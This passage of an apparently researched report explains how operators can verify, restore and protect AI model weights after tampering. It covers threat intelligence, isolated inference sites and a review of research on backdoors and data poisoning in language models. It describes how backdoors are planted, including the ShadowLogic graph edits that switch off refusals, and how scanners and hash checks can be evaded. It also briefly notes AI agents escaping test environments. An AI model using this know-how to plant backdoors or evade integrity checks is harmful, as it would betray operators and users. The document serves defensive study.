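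Attackers already break into BMCs. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The flaw lets a remote attacker bypass the login, and Cybersecurity News reported that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The researcher HD Moore disclosed several more BMC vulnerabilities in summer 2026, and CNN reports that they offer a way into the kind of systems that Eclypsium studied.

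DPUs have had serious flaws too. In a 2026 talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov of Eclypsium presented a way around secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. Secure boot checks that only approved software runs when a device starts. Lyakhov used the flaw to build what he describes as the first known DPU bootkit, malicious software that loads before the operating system. He then showed that the DPU could attack its host's memory.

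A DPU is a separate computer, so reinstalling the host's software may not remove a bootkit from it. Staff might take 12 minutes to hash and load the verified weights, as in the earlier time budget, and an attacker who still controls the DPU could then alter them again in less than a minute. Staff should therefore isolate the server, check or reinstall the firmware of its DPU and BMC, and only then restore the weights. If they can't establish that the firmware is clean, moving the model to another server is safer.

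An operator can also enforce the same rules at both the DPUs and a separate gateway in front of the model store, so that an attacker who takes over a DPU still can't write to the store. The gateway should have different administrators and preferably different software, since one flaw or stolen password might otherwise give an attacker control of both.

### RAND's design for an isolated site

A more drastic option is to remove most of the connections. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites that run trained models while protecting them from the most capable nation states. RAND places these sites at Security Level 5. According to *Security*, a FAR.AI talk, Level 1 is for defence against amateurs, Level 3 against criminal syndicates or insiders, and Level 5 against a nation state that has made the site a priority target.

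The design begins with strict partitions, so that breaking into one part doesn't give access to the rest. Data diodes connect parts that need to exchange information. A data diode is hardware that physically carries data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who takes over the computers at both ends still can't send data backwards through it. A firewall can enforce the same rule, but only while its software and settings remain intact.

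RAND also calls for formally verified protocols between the partitions, meaning protocols mathematically proven to follow their specifications. Designers could try to prove, for example, that no sequence of messages from the inference partition can make the storage partition accept a write. Testing can cover only some of the possible sequences. However, a proof holds only if its assumptions are true, so one that assumed a network card could never write to memory would not rule out an attack like Eclypsium's. Proofs are much easier for small systems, which is a good reason to keep features minimal and purpose-built, as RAND insists.

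RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It believes developers could build them today with proven technology, but detailed design and prototyping still need to be done.

Comer and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). Comer works at RAND, though their slides don't link the two projects. They started with the losses an AI data centre has to prevent, then removed every process and feature it could do without. Their design has fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what people can bring in. Its users have to tolerate delays and intermittent service. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

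### How would an isolated site receive an urgent rollback?

The easiest solution is to store several verified versions inside the site in advance. The outside operator then only needs to send a new signed list approving one of them, as in The Update Framework. The list might be a few kilobytes, so even a very slow diode could deliver it almost immediately.

A replacement that isn't already on site is harder to deliver. Sending a 1-terabyte checkpoint through a 10-gigabit diode would take about 13 minutes, but the receiver can't use the diode to ask for missing pieces. If the sender divides the file into the 122 million blocks from the earlier hash-tree example, and one block in 10,000 is lost at random, the first transmission would leave about 12,200 gaps, a second about one, and a third almost certainly none. All three would take about 40 minutes, and the receiver could check every block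 against the signed root before using it. Adding error-correcting data would probably be quicker than sending the file three times.

Staff could instead carry the checkpoint in on a drive. This avoids the diode but adds travel time. An attacker could also get in through the drive, so the site has to inspect it before connecting it to anything important.

People outside the site also need to know whether the rollback worked. An inference site has to send out answers, so it presumably has an outbound route that could also carry a short signed status message. The designers would have to include this message from the start, because the software can't be changed later. If the attacker got in through a flaw in the software, repairing it would also require the kind of change that the site is designed to prevent.

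Intermittent contact also weakens protection against freeze attacks. If the site receives updates once a week, its signed timestamps must stay valid for at least a week. An attacker who blocked the next delivery could keep a withdrawn model in service until the timestamp expired.

These delays may be acceptable for analysing intelligence reports overnight, but they are harder to accept in emergency response, where RAND also recommends such sites. An emergency service would probably need a second site or a procedure for working without the model during a rollback.

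### Bad weights on a permitted route

Diodes and firewalls control where data can go, but they can't detect a backdoor in a checkpoint. Suppose an attacker in the training zone alters the weights just before the developer saves them. The upload to the holding area succeeds because the training zone is allowed to write there. If staff then approve and sign the checkpoint, the inference servers are allowed to read it, and the backdoor reaches users without breaking any network rules.

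Checking signatures at the gateway would stop an unsigned substitute but not this checkpoint, because its signature is genuine.

Segmentation still helps, because the training zone has no direct route to inference. Every new checkpoint has to pass through the signing zone, where staff can compare hashes and run tests, and an attacker in the training zone can't skip those checks.

The recovery zone would fetch the bad checkpoint along with the others, since it is on the approved list. But the attacker can't delete older versions in write-once storage, so a clean one may still be there when somebody discovers the backdoor. Staff would then have to work out which version is clean.

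## How does threat intelligence change what is checked and restored?

An operator's own records may not show which version is clean. If an attacker alters a checkpoint and signs it through a developer's stolen account, it passes every check, and the operator learns of the tampering only when someone else discovers it and reports it. Such reports are a form of threat intelligence, which is information about attackers' methods, tools and traces, shared so that others can look for them.

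A useful report gives the operator something to search for or change:

| Item in the report | What the operator does with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of altered files | Searches the model registry and disks for copies |
| Compromised accounts or keys, with dates | Revokes their access and suspends the versions they signed |
| Vulnerable software versions | Patches the affected machines before restoring the weights |
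| The attacker's network addresses | Blocks them and searches old logs for connections |
| Known triggers | Adds them to the tests that each version has to pass |
| Methods | Looks for the traces that each method leaves |

Investigators get most of these items from logs. After its breach in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. Other operators could prepare such a model in advance, but they should keep a verified copy outside the systems they may have to investigate.

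Hugging Face's public disclosure explains how the attacker got in but lists no file hashes or network addresses, so other companies can't use it to search their own logs for the same attacker.

### A shared vocabulary and format

Two companies might report the same attack under different names, such as "poisoned checkpoint" and "backdoored weights". MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues that give attacks standard names. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. Both list tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. ATLAS has separate techniques for poisoning training data, manipulating a model directly and compromising the AI supply chain. An analyst could label PoisonGPT, the altered model that Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face, as both direct model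 manipulation and supply chain compromise.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA added ATT&CK to its incident reporting form in November 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that standard terms help the agency connect incidents that might otherwise look unrelated. If model weights were tampered with, ATT&CK alone would describe the stolen account well but not what the attacker did to the model.

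STIX is a standard format that lets software read such reports. A STIX indicator contains a pattern to look for, such as a file's SHA-256 hash, and the date from which it applies. It can also have an expiry date and a confidence score from 0 to 100. Other records can link the indicator to an ATLAS technique or show that a second organisation has seen the same pattern. The indicator's creator can revoke it if it turns out to be wrong.

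STIX 2.1 has no record type for AI models. A report can describe a checkpoint as an ordinary file, but without an agreed extension it has no standard way to record which base model the file came from or which layer the attacker changed.

### Following one report through the system

Suppose a developer releases a new version of a model every two weeks. An operator is running version 26, with version 25 as its rollback target. On 18 May, the developer reports that an attacker has had access to its signing account since 3 March.

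| Version | Signed | Status after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 February | Verified |
| 21 | 25 February | Verified |
| 22 to 26 | 11 March to 6 May | Suspended |

The operator then takes these steps:

1. Staff confirm the report through a contact at the developer whom they already know.
2. They sign a new approved list without versions 22 to 26, and change the rollback target to version 21.
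3. They search the registry for every server running a suspended version, and for every compressed copy or retrained model made from one.
4. They roll those servers back to version 21.
5. They block the compromised account and the attacker's addresses, and search the logs for connections since 3 March.
6. They add any known trigger to the tests for future versions.

If every server runs version 26, removing it from the approved list will stop the whole service once the servers' keys expire. Staff may want to load version 21 before the new list takes effect, unless the model can run commands or use credentials.

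An attacker who controls a signing account may be able to put a false date on a signature, so the operator should take signing dates from the append-only log, which the attacker couldn't change. Rejecting everything the account ever signed would be simpler, but it would also discard versions 20 and 21.

Converted copies are easy to miss. If the operator compressed version 23 and signed the result, that signature is still valid and the operator's own key is safe, but the weights came from a suspended file. Staff can find such copies only if the registry lists them as descendants of version 23.

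An operator who kept only Sysart's minimum of three versions would have versions 24, 25 and 26. All three are now suspended, so the operator would have nothing to restore.

A suspended version may be unaltered. The developer may have hashes from its training system that the attacker couldn't reach. If version 26 matches its original hash, the developer can sign it again with a new key and the operator can put it back on the list. Without such a record, users lose ten weeks of improvements even if nobody altered the weights.

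The estimated date of the break-in may also change. If the developer later finds that the attacker got in on 20 February, version 21 loses its verified status too, and the operator has to roll back a second time, to version 20. An operator who can tolerate a slightly older model might go straight to version 20.

### Why the hash of a bad file is a weak indicator

Suppose a report gives the hash of a backdoored checkpoint. The attacker picks 30 weights that hardly affect the output and flips the lowest bit of some of them. Each bit can be flipped or left alone, so the number of possible files is:

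2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

Several model files can contain the same backdoor even if only one matches the hash in a threat report. An attacker could give every victim a different file, so a check for the reported hash could miss the others.

The hash of an approved file doesn't have this weakness, because any change to the file makes the check fail. If servers load only approved files, a list of bad hashes adds little protection at load time. The list is more useful for finding past mistakes, such as a bad file that the operator approved or a copy of one left on a disk.

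A report could describe the attacker's edit instead of the whole file. This would help with modified models from public hubs, which differ from the original even when they are honest. The operator subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones to get a list of changes, d, and compares it with the known edit, k:

similarity = (d · k) / (‖d‖ ‖k‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two sets of changes have the same pattern and usually close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a known edit changes two weights by (0.8, −0.6), and the attacker adjusts it to (0.79, −0.61). The hash is completely different, but the similarity is 0.9999.

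The attacker can still avoid this check by putting the backdoor in different neurons. Lazarus needed only a few neurons, so many other sets may work. Publishing the edit would give everyone a working backdoor, and publishing a trigger would let anyone activate the backdoor in models that operators haven't yet replaced. Both are better shared in confidence, at least until the affected operators have rolled back.

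Some indicators take more effort to evade:

| Indicator | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Changes one weight |
| Network address | Rents another server |
| Trigger or known edit | Makes a new backdoor, which can take only minutes |
| Stolen credential | Steals another one |
| Method | Develops a different kind of attack |

Credentials are especially valuable because revoking one removes the attacker's access, whereas an attacker can get around a blocked file hash by uploading a different file. Methods stay useful longest but are harder to turn into an automatic check. For example, the statistical detector for Lazarus looked for traces of a method but also flagged some clean models.

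Behaviour is also hard to disguise, because the attacker must eventually use the altered model. A backdoored agent might download a program or send credentials to an unfamiliar address, regardless of which neurons contain the backdoor. The consultancy Ankura (2026) gives similar advice about ClosedQuorum, Windows malware that has several commercial AI models vote on its next action. Ankura points readers to file hashes but favours monitoring for suspicious behaviour over simply blocking domains. One example of such behaviour is traffic to AI services alongside theft of login data. Companies often use the same AI services for ordinary work, so the traffic alone would be a poor sign of an attack.

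### Who would pass on the report?

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. Many industries already have an ISAC, where companies share information about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House cyber director's office would set up the new one.

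Progress on the AI information-sharing centre has been slow. In February 2026, senior CISA official Nick Andersen called the work an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There was still no public sign of a launch by late November. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centres, which would at least avoid the wait.

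Who belongs to the centre may matter more than whether it is new. Banerjee and Aarne criticise the government's plan for focusing on critical industries that use AI and leaving out the companies that develop it. A centre without developers would be little help in the signing-account example, where the developer has the information its customers need. Banerjee and Aarne would include five leading developers, four cloud companies and the national security agencies. The agencies would share alerts, unpublished software flaws and evidence about who was behind an attack, while the companies would share incident reports and new methods. Their list has no public model hub, which seems a mistake given how easily altered models can spread through one.

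Other channels cover parts of the problem. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security. In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and government engineers confirm, prioritise and fix software flaws. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, quotes an official who said one aim was to avoid duplicating work on the same flaws. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool that looks for duplicate reports, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Gold Eagle might warn operators about a flaw in a model server or DPU, but a backdoored checkpoint isn't a software flaw in the usual sense.

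Responsibility within the government is also unclear. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that when Gold Eagle started, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the president's new AI task force, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with critical industries.

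Developers also have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it lacks government members and legal protection for sensitive commercial information.

A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), comes closer to what an operator needs. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for reporting incidents and near misses, similar to the one NASA runs for aviation. The system would notify affected organisations and could publish tests and detection rules. Contributors include Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the alliance behind SAFE has 120 organisations. But SAFE was only a draft for discussion when it appeared in August 2026.

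### Why companies share so little

Customers may sue a company that admits to distributing altered weights. A detailed report might also reveal how the company trains or protects its models, and competitors who exchange such details could break antitrust law. Many companies therefore prefer to wait before disclosing. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that AI firms often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had escaped test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found the incidents. A four-hour rollback makes little difference after such a long delay.

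The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law addressing the legal risks of sharing threat information. It protects companies that share this information from some liability and antitrust claims, and exempts the information from disclosure rules. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's approach to AI threats relies heavily on the voluntary cooperation this law supports.

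The US cyber information-sharing law lapsed for six weeks in late 2025 and three days in early 2026, and it expires again on 11 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A House bill would extend it to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate hasn't agreed.

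It's unclear how much the lapses have mattered. Thirty-five business groups told Congress in a letter that fast sharing depends on legal certainty, though their members would benefit from the protection. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, which shares threat information, said he hadn't seen much change without a long-term extension. For AI, the law's scope may be a bigger problem than its expiry date. Bureaucracy Times reports that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said uncertainty about liability discourages companies from sharing information about AI tools.

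Banerjee and Aarne want an explicit safe harbour for reports of attacks on models, because existing antitrust protections may not cover subjects such as data poisoning. A stolen signing key or an attacker's address is probably easier to share under current law, since it resembles other cyber threat indicators. A description of how poisoned text got past a developer's filters is less clearly covered, and it would also reveal to competitors how the filters work.

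Secrecy slows the government's own sharing of threat intelligence. GAO reported in 2023 that CISA planned to make it easier to release the unclassified parts of indicators held in classified systems.

Mandatory reporting could help where voluntary sharing fails. A pending US rule would generally require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they had occurred. These reports would come too late to guide the first victim's rollback, but they could help other operators who haven't yet noticed the same attack. The final rule was still under White House review in November 2026, so it isn't known which companies it will cover.

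### When the intelligence is false

An attacker can also use a false threat report to force a downgrade. Suppose version 21 has a known bypass for its safety training and version 22 fixes it. The attacker sends a false report that someone compromised the developer's signing account on 3 March. If the operator believes the report, it withdraws version 22 and restores version 21. Version numbering in The Update Framework wouldn't prevent this, because the operator itself would sign the new list.

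A false report could also discredit a good version just before an important deployment, or cause repeated outages. Honest reports can be wrong too. Hugging Face had to separate the attacker's real actions from decoys, and a less careful investigator might have reported the decoys as indicators.

The operator should accept reports only over a channel that authenticates the sender, because anyone can create a STIX record that names another organisation as its creator. An authenticated report can still be false, since the sender may be mistaken or an attacker may have broken into its systems.

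Corroboration helps only if the sources are independent. If two sources each have a 5% chance of making the same false claim, and their errors are independent, the chance that both make it is 0.25%. If the second source republishes the first, the chance is still 5%. Threat feeds often copy from one another, so five matching reports may all come from one mistake.

Evidence the operator can check is better than a second opinion. If a report says an attacker used a signing account, the developer can look in the public log for signatures it didn't make. If the report says a checkpoint has a backdoor, staff can compare the file with the developer's original hash or try the trigger on an isolated copy. Finding such a signature or confirming the trigger is strong evidence that the report is true, though a failed search doesn't prove it false.

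The limits on automatic action should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An authenticated report could automatically start extra hash checks and pause new deployments of the named version, since neither interrupts the service. Withdrawing a version already in use, or changing the rollback target, should require two people's approval. Waiting for approval is risky if the report is true, so the operator could meanwhile stop the model from running commands or using credentials. That would prevent much of the possible damage and is easy to reverse.

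Staff should suspend disputed versions without deleting them, and record which report led to each suspension. If the sender withdraws a report, staff can find and reconsider every change that depended on it. Indicators should expire unless someone renews them, because a network address that belonged to an attacker in March may belong to a legitimate company by June.

An attacker might block true reports, much as a freeze attack blocks new approved lists. The remedy is also similar. The sender issues a short signed message every hour, even when there is nothing to report, so that a missing message raises an alarm.

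## When does restoring a verified version leave the problem in place?

A correct warning and a fast rollback solve the problem only if the restored version is clean and the attacker changed nothing else that affects the model's answers. The operator also has to be able to trust the check, shut the attacker out and deal with whatever the altered model has already done.

### When the approved version was already bad

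If an attacker poisoned the training data, the backdoor was in the checkpoint before anyone hashed it, so restoring the checkpoint restores the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison this takes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

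Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In these tests, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more malicious data.

The group didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it further on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. The results show that a backdoor is easy to plant, but they don't establish whether it would still work once the model reached users.

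Banerjee describes an accidental case that reached users. Grok 4 learned from X posts full of Pliny the Liberator's prompts for bypassing safety rules, and typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's own safety rules. The security company Semgrep's article *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This conflicts with Banerjee and Aarne's claim about DeepSeek R1.

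Developers often build several releases on the same pretrained model, so going back one release may not remove a problem in that model. Another developer's model is a safer fallback, though both developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

### Can a backdoor be impossible to detect?

Restoring a verified version leaves the problem in place if that version already contains a backdoor that verification missed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, a backdoor can be hidden so that testing the model doesn't reveal it. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly makes the model check whether the least important digits of an application form a valid digital signature of the rest. If they do, the model approves the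 loan. Otherwise it behaves normally.

The company can sell the right digits to applicants. To find even one application that triggers the backdoor, a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

This method works on any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from black-box testers, who can send inputs and see the outputs. A white-box tester also has the weights and training data, and might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. For white-box testers, the 2022 proofs cover only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random neurons. The malicious trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but picks starting numbers that only look random. Detecting the pattern in them would require solving a problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

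Hashing would still detect a swapped model, but these proofs matter when the trainer is the attacker, because then there is no clean original to compare with.

The 2022 white-box backdoors may also be less powerful than they sound. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the Fourier version, someone without the key can manipulate the model at least as well as the person who planted the backdoor. Their own method gives the trainer a large advantage and works on deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored model from an honest one. However, it requires three things:

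- The first layer must be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input must cause only limited changes in the output, and the reverse.
- The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because they learn their first layer during training. The backdoor also has a narrower effect than those in Lazarus or BadEngram. It lets the trainer change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which could help someone disguise a forbidden image as a permitted one.

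Other work is getting closer to the models in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the white-box approach to trained image classifiers with many layers. It also describes a method by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers language models but relies on cryptographic obfuscation that is still impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether white-box undetectability is possible for models in general. An operator who has a language model's weights may therefore still be able to find backdoors by searching for them, but one who has only an API should assume that no test can detect some backdoors.

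### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect to how people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some fixed number, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Suppose the fixed number is 100 and the user wants 7 + 5. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks three other questions:

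7 + 40 = 47

5 − 40 = −35, which becomes 65

47 + 65 = 112, which becomes 12

The answer is right, although the user never asked for 7 + 5. If each question has an independent 85% chance of a correct reply, all three replies are correct 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

The defences for AI models also run the model on random inputs in place of the user's input, then combine its answers to work out the one the user wanted. Random inputs will hardly ever trigger a backdoor that affects only rare inputs. The defender doesn't need to see the weights.

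This method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct answers to different questions. The 2024 proofs apply where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. There is no such formula for repairing a web server, so the method can't yet clean a coding agent. A simpler defence, from the 2022 paper, adds random noise to every input, but works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker alters inputs to set off the backdoor.

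The same paper shows that signature-based backdoors can survive a few more rounds of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes more specialised training that removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Any such training changes the weights, so the operator has to approve the result as a new version.

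### How well do backdoor scanners work?

A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack has a suspect model generate text without a prompt, hoping it will repeat poisoned text it memorised. The scanner then looks for recurring phrases and tests whether any of them acts as a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

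*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether models repeat their poisoned training data. The researchers planted a backdoor related to Harry Potter and collected 512 short samples of unprompted text, only one of which was related to the backdoor. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain about 20 related ones, so a scanner that collected that many might still detect the backdoor. The related sample also stood out when the researchers compared the suspect model with a second one.

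Another scanner examines the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It found none of 16 backdoors when the attacker kept them out of the layers it examines and added misleading changes to those layers. In eight of those 16 cases the misleading changes were random noise, and the backdoors still worked every time. A published scanner may therefore be nearly useless against an attacker who has read the paper, even if it is good at catching careless ones.

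Some poisoning has no trigger phrase. For example, a model might mention a particular company whenever someone asks for a poem. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that methods for reconstructing triggers can't work in such cases.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) instead compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method first finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then collects both models' answers to those tasks and looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's. Tests on 216 poisoned models gave good results with few false alarms. But the method can find an attack only if the attacker's task is on the auditor's list, and an attacker who influenced only a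 third of the answers would stay below the 60% threshold.

The choice of scanner also matters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that BEAT, a black-box detector, failed on backdoors in the layer that turns tokens into numbers, because those backdoors didn't behave as BEAT assumes. Semgrep concludes that no method reliably detects backdoors. That seems right for deliberate attackers, but a scan is still worth running because it may catch careless ones.

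Banerjee suggests that a developer with a trustworthy record of the training data could also run all of it through the finished model and look for misbehaviour, which could reveal both the backdoor and its trigger. Just processing the text would take roughly a third as much computation as training on it. The method would miss inductive backdoors, where the model infers the trigger and the behaviour from harmless-looking examples that contain neither.

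Filtering the data in advance has similar limits. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They recommend adding AI control, which means accepting that a model may be compromised and monitoring it to block harmful actions. This is probably the best option for an operator with no version it can trust, because an agent that can't reach credentials, for example, can't leak them even if its weights have been tampered with.

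### Changes outside the weights

A server combines the weights with a computation graph, which lists the operations to perform and their order. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) planted a backdoor in this graph without changing any trained weights.

Researchers gave two models 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts and averaged each model's internal values for each group. The difference between a model's two averages was a set of numbers that could switch off its refusals. The researchers then added operations to the model's computational graph that apply these numbers when a trigger phrase appears. The graph also removes the phrase from the input and leaves a marker in the model's cache, so the backdoor stays active for the rest of the conversation.

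The original Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B refused all the harmful test requests. The altered versions complied with 62% and 70% of them when the trigger was present. Answers took only 1.2% longer, which few operators would notice.

Hashing only the weights would miss this attack, as would checking the weights in accelerator memory. A signature covering every file in the model's bundle would detect it if the publisher signed the bundle before the attack. Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph and keeping a public registry of approved graphs. Optimising a model for particular hardware also changes the graph, so the new graph needs its own approved hash, as converted weights do.

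Other parts of the system can change a model's behaviour too:

| Component | What an attacker could do | What the operator should hash |
|---|---|---|
| Computation graph | Add hidden operations | Every operation, connection and constant |
| Tokenizer | Make the model read one word as another | The vocabulary and the rules for splitting text |
| Prompt template | Add instructions around every user's message | The template as the server loads it |
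| Adapter | Add learned behaviour to an approved model | Each adapter, and the list of approved combinations |
| System prompt | Change what the model tries to do | The fixed text, before the server fills in details such as the date |
| Settings and filters | Turn off a safety filter | The complete configuration |
| Server program | Rewrite answers after the model produces them | The program and the libraries it uses |

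Adapters deserve particular attention because people share them freely. *TokenScanner* (2026) looks for backdoors in adapters for image-generating models by trying every token in the vocabulary. In one test, it flagged none of the 120 clean adapters used for each kind of attack. Many words close in meaning or spelling to the trigger also set off the backdoor, which makes it easier to find.

If the operator has signed copies of all these parts, restoring them takes little longer than restoring the weights alone. But staff may restore only the weights, confirm that the hash matches, and put the altered graph or template back into service.

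### When the signer, converter or verifier is compromised

In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described an altered version of a compiler, the program that turns source code into software. It inserted a backdoor into every program it compiled, including new versions of the compiler. The backdoor was no longer in the source code, so reading the code would not reveal it. Semgrep applies the lecture to AI.

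The program that compresses a model for deployment could also reintroduce a backdoor after a rollback. Suppose an operator verifies version 25, compresses it with a program that adds a backdoor, and signs the result. When staff discover the backdoor, they go back to version 24 and compress it with the same program, which adds the backdoor again. Signature checks don't detect it either time, because the operator signs each model after compression.

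The operator can guard against this by compressing each model on two separately managed machines, with software from different sources, and comparing the results. Compressing a finished model is a short calculation, so it is much easier to repeat exactly than months of training. It is much better to use two programs that give identical results, because an attacker could hide a small edit among any rounding differences.

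Repeating the training doesn't always expose a dishonest trainer. In the white-box backdoors Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the trainer follows the agreed procedure and changes only the random starting numbers. A verifier who repeats the training from the recorded starting numbers will get the same weights and approve them. The verifier therefore has to supply the random numbers, or several organisations have to generate them together so that no single organisation controls the result.

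A compromised verifier is harder to notice than a broken one. Staff can test a verifier by giving it corrupted files, but an attacker might alter it to accept just one extra hash, the backdoored model's. The altered verifier would still reject every test file, so it would appear to work. A second verifier, with different code and administrators, should catch the backdoored model unless the attacker compromises both.

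A stolen signing key also lets bad weights pass verification. Requiring two people to approve each model doesn't help if both of their keys are on the same server. Each key should be in separate hardware, and each person should compute the weights' hash independently before signing.

If the verifier, the keys or the approved versions may be compromised, the operator has to rebuild the verifier from a trusted source, replace the keys and check the approved versions again before restoring the model. This could easily extend recovery from a few hours to several days.

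### When the attacker stays, or has permission

Rollback solves the problem only if the attacker can't repeat the attack. Suppose an attacker alters a server's weights an hour after each restoration. If the operator checks the hash every hour, detection takes 30 minutes on average, and restoring the server takes another 20. In an average cycle of 110 minutes, the server runs the right weights for 60 minutes, runs the altered ones for 30 and is offline for 20. Users therefore get the attacker's model 27% of the time, even though the automation works as designed.

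An attacker who knows the schedule of checks can keep altered weights in use for longer by changing them just after each check. Checking at unpredictable times prevents this. The operator should also treat a second alteration as evidence that the attacker still has access, and stop restoring that server until someone has found out how the attacker got in.

An insider may not need to break in. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attack a model's integrity, and are especially concerned about executives. Senior managers can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Junior researchers have less authority but work directly with the training data and weights. Legal uncertainty also weakens deterrence, because it's untested whether US computer-crime law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert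 a model, unless a foreign government is involved.

Hashes and signatures can't solve this, because they show that a change was approved, and the insider may be the person who approves changes. Dividing the authority to approve changes helps. The people who train a model shouldn't be able to approve it alone, the second approver should report to a different manager, and no executive should be able to waive the rule. An outside auditor can hold a copy of the approval log, so that even a chief executive can't rewrite it undetected.

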